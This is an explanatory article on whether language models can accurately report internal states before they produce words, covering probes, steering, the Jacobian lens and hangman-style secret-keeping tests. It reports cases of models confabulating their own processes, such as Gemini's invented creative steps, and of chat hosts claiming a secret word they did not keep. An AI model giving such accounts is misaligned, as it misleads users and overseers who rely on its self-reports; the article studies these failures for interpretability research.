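# Asking Language Models to Report Internal States That Precede Words

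## What is being asked, and the background needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. People sometimes ask a model what was going on inside it before it answered. A user might write, "Tell me what is in your mind before you put it into words." Researchers ask narrower versions of this question. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models, "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude, the company's model, to think silently of a sport and then name it. The research paper it summarizes, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply."

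A model's answer to such a request is a self-report, which is a claim about its own internal state. Here the claim is about a pre-verbal state, which is a pattern of numbers inside the network before the network has produced any text expressing it. Neither term implies that the model feels anything.

One reason to ask models about their internal states is that interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, would take less effort if models could describe themselves accurately. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* proposes training models so that their self-descriptions agree with their behaviour and mechanisms. A second reason is oversight. Anthropic points out that people can usually read only what a model writes, although much of its reasoning happens silently. Developers also use models' self-ratings of sentiment when they assess model welfare. *LLMs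 struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* says that people could probe models' welfare, preferences and alignment with more confidence if models explained themselves faithfully, but that nobody yet knows to what extent they can.

### The puzzle

Three claims about the request each look right.

- A report consists of words.
- The thing the user wants described has no words yet.
- A valid report must state that thing, and not something made up in answering.

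Together they seem to rule out an honest answer. The state contained none of the words the model produces. The model supplied them while answering, so what it reports appears to be made up.

Human practice suggests that this argument is too hasty. The forum essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* draws a comparison with Focusing, Gendlin's introspective method, in which a person with a vague feeling tries out different words and keeps the ones that fit. Suppose someone asks what piece of clothing the feeling would be, and the person, noticing a pressure around the head, answers "a helmet". The feeling was not itself a word, and the person found "helmet" only while answering. The answer still carries information about the feeling, because a tightness around the waist would have led to a different answer. Words found later can therefore report an earlier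 state, but only if that state helped produce them.

Language models do produce reports with that fault. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, the last of which included reading the poem aloud several times, something the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the whole account most plausibly came from imitating how human writers talk about their work. Such an account is a confabulation, a plausible story about one's own state or reasons that those states or reasons did not produce. They accept a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state. This is one of several competing criteria for a valid report.

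Reading the answer more closely will not separate the two cases. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) observes that models train on text full of people introspecting, so they have learned to sound introspective whether or not an internal state underlies what they say. Finding out whether a state produced a report requires examining the state itself, which takes some knowledge of how a model computes a word.

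### From a prompt to a word

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token is often a whole word, while in other languages the pieces tend to be smaller. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The prompt is the text a user submits, and the context is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far.

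Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Small models have about a dozen layers, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126, with 16,384 numbers in each vector. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft describes the computation at each token position as a residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a model with 126 layers computes 12,600 of these residual-stream vectors before it produces any output.

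Only one component of a layer, attention, brings in information from other positions. In simplified form, the output of attention at position *i* is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones:

aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, summing over j ≤ i

The weight wᵢⱼ is larger when the vector at position *j* is more similar to the one at *i*, and the weights add up to one. Real models first multiply the vectors by learned matrices and compute many such sums in parallel, but the restriction to earlier positions remains. Appending a question to a conversation therefore leaves the activations over the earlier text unchanged, and the question can affect only the positions that follow.

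The textbook's example of attention also shows how an activation differs from a word. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could refer to the chicken (if the next words are "was too tired") or the road (if they are "was too wide"). The vector at the token "it" may carry aspects of both the chicken and the road.

Lower layers mostly represent the token at the current position, and the highest layers usually represent the next token. At the end of a prompt, the next token is the first token of the answer. A Northeastern University course page traces this change for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" by converting the vector into a word at successive depths. The resulting words are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

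After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, and obtains one score for every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama 3.1. A function named softmax turns the scores u into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σ exp(uⱼ), summing over the whole vocabulary

A forward pass is one run through the layers, from the context to these probabilities. The software around the network then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, after the context "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. If the software draws "all", it adds that token to the context and runs a new forward pass, after which "the" is the most probable token at 0.77.

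A reader who sees "all" cannot tell how close "the" came to being chosen, because sampling discards that information. The same loss affects the first word of a self-report, which then influences the words that follow. A report of several sentences takes many forward passes, and in each one the model can draw, through attention, on activations from before the answer began. This makes a grounded report possible, meaning one that would change if the state it describes were different. But each pass also takes in the answer so far, so a model that has begun with "I pictured them on the savanna" can continue coherently from that sentence alone.

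### Three readings of "before words"

With these parts in hand, the phrase "before words" turns out to have three readings, which concern time, format and vocabulary.

In the temporal sense, "precede words" means before any token of the answer exists. The relevant activations are those over the prompt, up to the position from which the model will produce its first token. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) takes measurements at nine token positions, the earliest of which comes before all of the model's written reasoning. In Anthropic's sport experiment, the equivalent moment is after the instruction and before the model names a sport. A state this early can still be easy to describe. If the model's activations already favour soccer, the word "soccer" describes what they favour.

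A model has states that precede its own answer, but none that precede all language, because the prompt is already text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that operators generally place a system prompt, an instruction that sets the model's role and tone, silently ahead of whatever the user types. The model computes its activations from all of those tokens. When a user writes "Tell me what is in your mind before you put it into words", the tokens "mind" and "words" are among the inputs to the state from which the answer will come.

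If the phrase refers to format, it means that the state does not take the form of words. Internal states are vectors both before and during an answer, so this reading does not single out the moment before answering. It does raise the question of how well a vector can be translated into words. The vector at "it" can combine the chicken and the road in varying proportions, while a single token can name only one of them. A longer phrase comes closer ("probably the chicken, possibly the road"), so the difference in format does not by itself make a state impossible to describe. But a report has a structure that the state may lack. *Introspection in LLMs*, a forum post on how to define the subject, treats an introspective state as a concept combined with a subject and an attitude, as in "I am thinking about bread". An activation for bread could be present without anything in the network that corresponds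 to "I am thinking about".

On the vocabulary reading, no word exists for the state. Some activations track the number of characters in a line of text, which English can describe with a phrase but not a single word. Others may track combinations of features that people have never had reason to name. Instruments are limited in a similar way. The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, can in its basic form find only concepts that correspond to a single token. Lacking a token is a serious difficulty only if no sentence could describe the state either.

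The claim that an internal state "has no words yet" can concern time, format or vocabulary, and its implications for self-reports depend on which is meant. If it concerns time, the model has not produced the words so far, but a later report can provide them. If it concerns format, it is true of everything a network computes, including whatever lies behind a correct answer about geography, so it is not an objection to self-reports in particular. If it concerns vocabulary, the model might be unable to report the state at all. Convincing examples of this last case are the hardest to give, because whoever presents one has to describe it.

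### Reading and changing activations without asking

To check a self-report, researchers need some knowledge of the state that does not come from the report. Two techniques recur throughout this literature.

A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction in the space of activations, that researchers fit in order to read one property from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique on image-recognition networks. The happiness probe of Martorell and Bianchi shows the procedure. They had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad, averaged the activations for each mood, took the difference between the two averages, and rescaled it to obtain a direction v. The score of any later activation h is then the dot product

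s = h · v

and a higher score means happier.

Researchers choose a probe's label, and they can get it wrong. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of truth probes. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to predict whether a statement was true, but Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes fail on changes as simple as negation. The probes may have picked up some other feature that accompanied truth in the training examples. To guard against this, Martorell and Bianchi told models to respond in the happiest way possible, deleted the instruction, and scored the response that remained. Across eight models and four moods or attitudes, the score moved in the right direction in all 32 cases. This is a good test of expressed happiness, but weaker evidence that the probe captures a state the model has not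 expressed.

Steering, or injection, means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. The activation h becomes

h + αv

where the number α sets the strength, and its sign determines whether the intervention strengthens or suppresses the concept. *Therefore I am. I Think* uses strengths of 4, 8 and 12 in both directions. Lindsey obtained a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting those on a control prompt. He then added it to the activations while the model answered a question about whether it noticed an injected thought.

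Steering provides a known cause, which a probe cannot. Because the researcher chose the vector, the researcher knows what a correct report would mention, and a report that changes when the vector changes must depend on it somehow. That dependence may still be shallow. Lindsey describes steering a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then write "love" only because the steering favours that word, without having recognised the state beforehand.

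Success with a probe also doesn't guarantee success with steering. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites work by Roy and colleagues in which directions taken from probes could detect signs of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but steering with those directions failed to correct it. Injection also puts a model in a situation that never occurs in training or ordinary use, and Lindsey cautions that the results may not carry over to normal conversation.

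## What a model has computed before its first answer token

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a sport and then name it in one word, and the prompt ends with a colon. One forward pass over the prompt produces next-token probabilities at every position. The software uses only the probabilities at the colon to choose the first answer token, because the prompt already supplies the next token at every earlier position.

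### Fixed probabilities, open word

If the model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.6 and "tennis" 0.4 at the colon, running it again on the same prompt will produce the same activations and probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences. But with ordinary sampling, about 60 runs in 100 will produce "soccer" and about 40 "tennis", and nothing in the network at the colon distinguishes the two groups.

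When the first word depends on a random draw, the most a model could truthfully report about it beforehand is a disposition, meaning a tendency to produce one word rather than another. "My answer is already soccer" would be false in all 100 runs, even those that produce "soccer", because the same state leads to "tennis" in the others. The model could, however, truthfully report in every run, "I lean towards soccer over tennis, by about three to two."

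The figure of 0.6 depends partly on the temperature, a number that operators set outside the network. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. At 0.5, they become proportional to their squares, 0.36 and 0.16, so the probability of "soccer" rises to 0.69. If the software always takes the most probable token, it picks "soccer" every time. Someone who knew the scores and this rule could predict the word with certainty, but the activations contain only the scores.

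The distinction between a disposition and a settled answer hardly matters for many prompts. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability goes to one word, so the model's disposition is strong enough to treat as a settled answer. The distinction matters most for open requests, and questions about what is on a model's mind are usually open.

### Information moves forwards and upwards

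Attention in layer 40 uses the vectors that layer 39 produced at the current position and earlier ones. It cannot use anything from layer 41 or above, even at positions the model has already finished processing. A result that first appears at layer 40 of the colon can therefore influence later positions only from layer 41 upwards, and a result that first appears at the last layer cannot influence them through attention at all.

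The top of the network connects back to the bottom through the output token, which the software draws from the final probabilities and feeds into the lowest layer at the next position. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that a model can extend its deliberation beyond its fixed number of layers only by writing tokens and taking them in again. This route carries little information. In Llama 3.1 405B, the final vector at each position holds thousands of numbers, whereas one token carries at most about 17 bits. In the example of soccer and tennis, the drawn word carries slightly less than one bit. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, count the lack of internal loops among the main differences between such models and brains, though they add that the stream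 of produced tokens forms a loop of a kind.

*MicroLens* (2026) demonstrates the upward movement directly. The experiment used a prompt about Russia for which the correct answer was "Moscow", and replaced the model's vector at the word "Russia" with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Japan. Replacing it at any layer up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 onwards the answer stayed "Moscow", because later positions already held the information they needed from that word. The vector at "Russia" presumably still identifies a country in those later layers, but the answer no longer depends on it.

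These restrictions limit what a later self-report can draw on. Suppose the model has written "Soccer" and the user asks what else it might have said. Later positions cannot access the final probabilities at the colon, but their upper layers can still use the middle-layer vectors from that position. If those vectors already favoured soccer with tennis close behind, an answer that mentions tennis could be based on them. If the preference formed only in the last few layers, little or nothing of it would be available later, and the model would have to reconstruct an answer from the text or by working through the prompt again. Whether a grounded report is possible therefore depends on how early in the stack of layers the relevant content appears, and finding out requires a way to read the middle layers.

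### Why a successful probe is not enough

A linear probe is the simplest tool for studying what a model has computed before its first answer token. Suppose a researcher fits one to activations at the colon to separate prompts that lead to "soccer" from prompts that lead to "tennis". If the probe's score predicts the answer on new prompts, the activation contains decodable information about the answer.

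A probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the network represents. An activation contains thousands of numbers, enough for a classifier to fit almost any set of labels. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks in which each word is given an arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They compared the probe's accuracy on these labels with that of the same kind of probe on the real property. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels, its accuracy on the real property reveals little about how the network represents that property.

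A probe can pass this check and still detect information that the model does not use. For example, a probe could probably decode the country from the vector at "Russia" above layer 21, even though replacing that vector does not change the answer. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need a causal test, such as steering along the probe's direction.

Probes also have a practical drawback. Each one detects only what a researcher chose in advance, so a probe for soccer and tennis would miss that a model was leaning towards rowing. Lenses avoid this by scoring every token in the vocabulary at once.

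### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens takes the vector hₗ from an intermediate layer l and treats it as if it came from the last layer. It applies the model's usual final steps, with W as the unembedding matrix and norm as a rescaling of the vector:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

The result is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. This works well in the later layers. In earlier layers, the model may represent the same concept along a different direction, and the output is often gibberish.

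The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a correction for the layers in between. Gurnee and colleagues construct it as follows.

1. They run the model on a passage of ordinary text and select a layer and a token position t.
2. They calculate how a very small change in the activation there would change the final-layer vector at the same position and at each later position t′. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
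3. They average the Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, which leaves one matrix Jₗ per layer.
4. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then proceed as with the logit lens.

In symbols, with E for the average:

Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t], over t, t′ ≥ t and passages

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

The averaging separates general tendencies from local ones. For example, a small push in one direction might raise the score of "soccer" by 1 in every context, while a push in another direction raises "goal" by 3 in a match report and lowers it by 3 in an essay about ambition. If the two contexts are equally common, the averages are 1 and 0, so the lens keeps only the link to "soccer". A high-ranking word may not be the model's next word, because the average also covers later positions.

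*J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue correctly, the model must identify the spider, which the prompt never names. With the logit lens, the lower layers yield continuations such as "been", "not" and "a", and "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, after which the top-ranked words shift to "legs" and "claws". The lenses differ more in an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), in which a model describes a ball game while avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42, the J-lens gives the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens yields fragments of punctuation at about 0.001.

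The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that its readout matches the model's eventual output. It predicts that output better than either of the others, but this is a fault when the aim is to find what the model has computed so far. Gurnee and colleagues tried a question that requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A trained correction learns whatever usually accompanies a concept, including conclusions the model has yet to draw at that layer. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger those further steps, so it stays closer to what the activation contains at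 that layer.

Each token also has its own J-lens vector at a given layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) proves that a small amount of steering raises the token's score fastest in this direction, on average across contexts. Researchers can thus use the same vector to detect a concept and to insert it.

Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, combinations of J-lens vectors can typically reproduce any activation. The J-space includes only the points that can be reached by adding a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Dehaene and Naccache stress that the same units carry everything else the model represents, so the J-space is not a separate compartment. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space. At the layers Gurnee and colleagues measured, these components accounted for at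 most about 10% of the variation in activations.

### Thinking of a sport

Gurnee and colleagues used these tools on the request that opens this section. For each of fourteen categories, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item and then name it, and they applied the J-lens at the colon just before the name. For sports, "Soccer" stood out in the upper-middle layers, and the model then answered "Soccer".

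The J-lens's ranking of ten candidate answers in each category usually agreed well with the ranking by final score, and the agreement increased with depth. Middle layers therefore contain some information about the lower-ranked candidates as well as the top one, which a model would need in order to report "soccer, but possibly tennis" later. However, the ranking is least accurate in the earlier layers, where later positions would have the most layers left to use it.

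To test whether this content causes the answer, they exchanged the model's soccer and rugby contents. If an activation has a coordinate of a along the soccer vector and b along the rugby vector, the swap produces

h′ = h + (b − a) · v_soccer + (a − b) · v_rugby

If the coordinates are 4 for soccer and 1 for rugby, for instance, the intervention removes three units of soccer, adds three units of rugby, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After this change at every token position, the model answered "Rugby".

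A larger version of the experiment used replacement items picked at random from outside the model's ten most likely answers. A trial counted as a success if the replacement entered the top five, which is a looser standard than requiring the model to say it. Swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials. This mostly confirms that the method works as intended, because J-lens vectors are built to make particular words more likely.

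The researchers also tested concept vectors obtained without the lens. To get each vector, they recorded the model's activation after "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. With all the changes scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder had no effect, so its 5% success rate had come from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

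The split favours the J-space part to some degree, because the researchers used word-promoting directions to define that part. But the vector itself did not come from those directions, and a gap of 59 to 5 is hard to attribute to the definition alone when the J-space part is such a small fraction of the vector. The result also strengthens the warning about probes, because a probe fitted to the whole concept vector could get most of its accuracy from the 93% that has almost no influence on what the model names.

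The swap covered every token position, so it shows that these directions control the answer, but it doesn't show when one sport became the favourite. The effect may also depend on the model. Nanda and two junior colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and found a weak but positive effect.

### Early, middle and late layers

A lens's output at the colon varies with depth, and Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three bands of layers. They number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. Below about 38, J-lens lists are mostly noise. Between about 38 and 92, they contain recognisable concepts, which often persist over several neighbouring positions. Above 92, they change with every token and match the word the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace and the last one the motor layers, by analogy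 with the control of movement.

These boundaries come from the lens itself, so the noise in the early band could mean that those layers hold no such concepts or that the lens cannot detect them. To test for a change without using the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in various proportions and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it lay close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the blend passed a threshold. This shows that something does change in the network at that depth, but it does not prove that earlier layers hold no such concepts. A later analysis gives a reason to expect the lens to fail in those layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors from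 replacing the remaining layers with a single averaged matrix, and in Qwen3-8B they grew with the distance to the output.

The boundaries also look less clear in other models. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found that the middle band appeared to be two or three overlapping bands.

A model can work through several steps of a sum in the middle and late layers of a single position, before the first token of its answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last token, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at about layer 71, followed by 42 roughly eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Experiments that replaced activations at various depths confirmed that the model used the intermediate results in that order. If asked what it had in mind just before answering, the model could name 21, 42 or 49 and be right about some layer each time,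 because "just before" specifies a position in the text but not a layer.

### Planning a rhyme

The examples so far concern the next word or the steps towards it. Rhymed verse shows whether a model also computes something about words further ahead, because the earlier words in a line have to lead to the rhyme at its end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an earlier Anthropic paper, traced this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

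Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the opening line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens already showed "fight", and the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". They had not inserted "morning", which comes before the rhyme. Nanda takes this to mean that the model represents the final word and also works out which word would lead up to it.

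"Light" and "morning" often occur together, so a push towards one might favour the other without any plan, and a single couplet is not enough to rule this out. Across a larger set of couplets, the J-lens recovered the expected rhyme considerably better than the logit lens did at the line break, where the next token gives no hint of the rhyme. Nanda's team could not reproduce the poetry result on Qwen and suggested that either they had made a mistake or the model was less capable. The evidence for planned rhymes detectable with the J-lens therefore comes mainly from Claude models.

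If the planning is real, a model could report more in advance than its probabilities for the first word. Two internal states could assign the same probability to "Prepared" but lead to different rhymes. A report such as "I was going to end on 'fight'" could be correct before the model had produced any of the line. The plan would still be a disposition, because sampling an unlikely word halfway through the line might force a different ending.

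### What the J-lens detects

All of these findings rely on the J-lens, and researchers disagree about why it works. Yan and colleagues interpret it as a forecast. Let y be the average of the final-layer vectors at the current and later positions. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of y from the present activation h:

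E[J] = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

A J-lens list would then approximate what the model is going to express over the rest of the text. In practice, the list depends heavily on a small number of position pairs. Most of the influence runs either to the same position and its neighbours or through certain positions that affect, or respond to, many others. When Yan and colleagues averaged over only the 10–20% of positions with the most influence, the lens recovered intermediate concepts more accurately. Because so much of the influence is local, "soccer" in the sport experiment's list could reflect preparation for the next word, the sport's name right after the colon, as much as a concept the model is holding for wider use.

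Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations are far from Gaussian, because a few of their values are vastly larger than the rest. They also note that an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. On their account, the weight a direction receives in the lens is the product of three quantities:

weight = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

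Here a is the average size of the effect that a push in that direction has on the final layer. The other two quantities, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how steady the effect is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and how similar it is across contexts (ρ_c). A direction with an effect of 10 and consistencies of 0.2 and 0.5 gets a weight of 1, so it ranks below a direction with an effect of only 2 but consistencies of 0.9, which gets 1.62.

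Ostrow and colleagues tested this on four open models and found that J-lens directions were more consistent than random ones on both measures. They also trained a small transformer to track several hidden variables whose persistence they controlled, and the lens ranked the variables in the order the theory predicts. Such a lens should find a document's topic but not a word's grammatical type, which changes from token to token. A state present only at the moment before an answer could have a strong effect and still rank low. The theory also partly explains why the J-space accounts for a small share of variance. None of the three quantities depends on how much activations vary along a direction, so the lens may well select directions that account for very little of the variation.

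Attempts to replicate the findings on other models have had mixed results. In the original work on Sonnet 4.5, swapping an unspoken intermediate concept redirected the answer in 70% of two-step questions. Replacing "spider" with "ant", for example, changed the number of legs from 8 to 6. On Qwen, Nanda found that inserting the answer directly worked better than inserting the intermediate. He suspects that his questions were too easy, because the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that a model can get from one to the other without a separate step. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, swaps of the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which is evidence for two distinct steps. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. It also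 reports a bias in both lenses. One component of every readout correlates with how frequent a token is in ordinary text (r = 0.656), which may partly explain why common words rank high. Nanda concludes that models have a working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens shows it imperfectly, missing some concepts and producing some false positives.

A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could all appear without indicating who bit whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026), interventions on the J-space did not change how models assigned such roles, but steering along the same directions affected what two of the three models said about the roles. A J-lens readout can therefore agree with a model's report about roles even when neither matches the assignment the model uses.

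The J-lens list may also omit something that determines the answer, so a model may have computed a concept that is missing from the list and be about to act on it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which the J-lens showed words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead" at the decisive position. Swapping the J-space part of the activation there left the model's acceptance rate at about 0.45. Swapping the rest of the activation reduced the rate to zero, as did swapping the whole activation.

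## Whether a model that says it is thinking of something has chosen anything

In the sport experiment, the model named its sport immediately after the colon where the researchers applied the lens. But a model hosting hangman says it has a secret word, prints a blank for each letter, and answers guesses for several turns before revealing the word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 test in which a user asked the chat products ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to host the game. All three claimed to have a word and answered when the user asked whether it contained an A. When the user then asked whether the word was written anywhere they could see, all three said it was not.

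Gemini's interface shows a summary of the reasoning the model writes before each reply. On the first turn, the secret word in the summary was "GALAXY". On the second, it was "JUNGLE", and Gemini told the user that the word had no A. Gemini's announcement that it had chosen a word was true on the first turn, but it had not kept that word by the second.

### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues argue that this failure is unavoidable for any system that works only from the visible conversation. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose replies follow the rule

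yₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's message at turn t, yₜ is the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before that turn. The agent's policy π assigns a probability to each possible reply. In these tasks, the agent privately chooses a secret s from a set D at the start, and the rules then determine the correct reply, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In hangman, D is the dictionary, and R specifies where the guessed letter occurs in the secret word.

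The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both hidden-state consistency and public underdetermination. Hidden-state consistency means that every reply is correct for the same fixed secret. Public underdetermination means that at least one other secret also fits the conversation until the rules of the game single one out.

The proof compares two secrets that fit the same conversation. Suppose the board shows "_ _ a _ _ _", so that "planet" and "orange" are both possible, and the user guesses G. The correct answer is "no" if the secret is "planet" and "yes" if it is "orange". But a public-only agent has the same input in both cases, so it answers "yes" with the same probability in both. To always be correct, it would need a probability of 0 for "planet" and 1 for "orange", which is impossible even if it answers at random.

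This argument assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same conversation. That assumption fails for a host that uses "planet" in every game, because "orange" is never the secret, so the contradiction doesn't arise. The host is still a public-only agent, since its replies depend only on the conversation and a fixed rule. Every reply is correct for "planet", and "orange" still fits the board after the player guesses A, so the host appears to meet both requirements as Baldelli and colleagues define them.

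A host could be less predictable. It could compute the word from the user's opening message, for instance by adding up the letters' positions in the alphabet and looking up the dictionary entry with that number. The message stays in the conversation, so the host can repeat the calculation at every turn. If the host also included its own first reply in the calculation, identical requests could lead to different words, because sampling varies the wording of that reply.

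The theorem does rule out a secret that differs between games with the same public history. A public-only agent cannot have "planet" as its secret in one such game and "orange" in another and be sure of answering correctly in both. Its secret must be a function of that history, s = g(H), although g may be too complicated for the user to work out. A human host can say exactly the same things in two games with different words in mind.

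Experiments can test whether models actually derive a stable word from the opening of a game. Some models strongly favour particular words. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, most often gave "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B most often gave "python".

### Forking the dialogue

To test whether anything fixes the word, Baldelli and colleagues play four turns and then copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular word. They test five words that fit the board, including the revealed one. The model passes if it confirms the revealed word and rejects the other four. A host that always uses "planet" would pass, so the test detects a fixed secret whether or not the model chose it at random.

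The experiments included 50 games for each combination of system, model and task, using two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3. In a second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness while a medical trainee asks about symptoms.

| What the system keeps between turns | Hangman, % passed | Diagnosis, % passed |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12 | 2–26 |
| Conversation plus a retrieval memory (four systems) | 0–14 | 0–50 |
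| All of the model's hidden reasoning | 82–98 | 16–82 |
| Private notes, updated when the model decides to | 6–92 | 10–68 |
| Private notes, updated after every turn | 30–100 | 16–96 |

The ranges cover the four models and, for private notes, three editing methods. Retrieval memories store and search what the two sides said, so they cannot retrieve a secret that nobody has said. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that these systems do no better than the conversation alone, although one reached 50% on diagnosis with GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 26% for the same model without it. Writing the secret down privately made the largest difference. Keeping all the hidden reasoning took about ten times as much context as keeping short notes, which were usually under 100 tokens.

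The test counts it as a failure when a model reveals its secret early, even though such a model may well have had one. Qwen3 32B had a strong tendency to reveal the illness early, and it never scored above 20% on diagnosis, even with its reasoning or notes available.

GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected all five candidates, including the one it named in the reveal branch. Baldelli and colleagues interpret this as caution when the model is unsure of the original secret. But a host that postponed its choice and picked afresh in each branch would do the same. If 100 words fitted the board equally well, it would confirm any given word 1% of the time and reject all five about 95% of the time. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several candidates in hangman, which is harder to explain even if the model postponed its choice.

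### Games with numbers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tried a simpler test on models from 2024 and early 2025. They told each model to think of an integer from 1 to 10, then asked 200 times for each number whether the model was thinking of it, restarting from the same conversation each time. If a model picks one number each time and answers honestly, its ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, because they answered "no" to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the result for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence. Even a total of exactly 1 would not prove that a model had chosen a number, because a model that chose nothing and answered "yes" to each question with a probability of one in ten would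 get the same total.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, extend this point to whole games. They use bulls and cows, in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough that a program can list, after each answer, all those that still fit.

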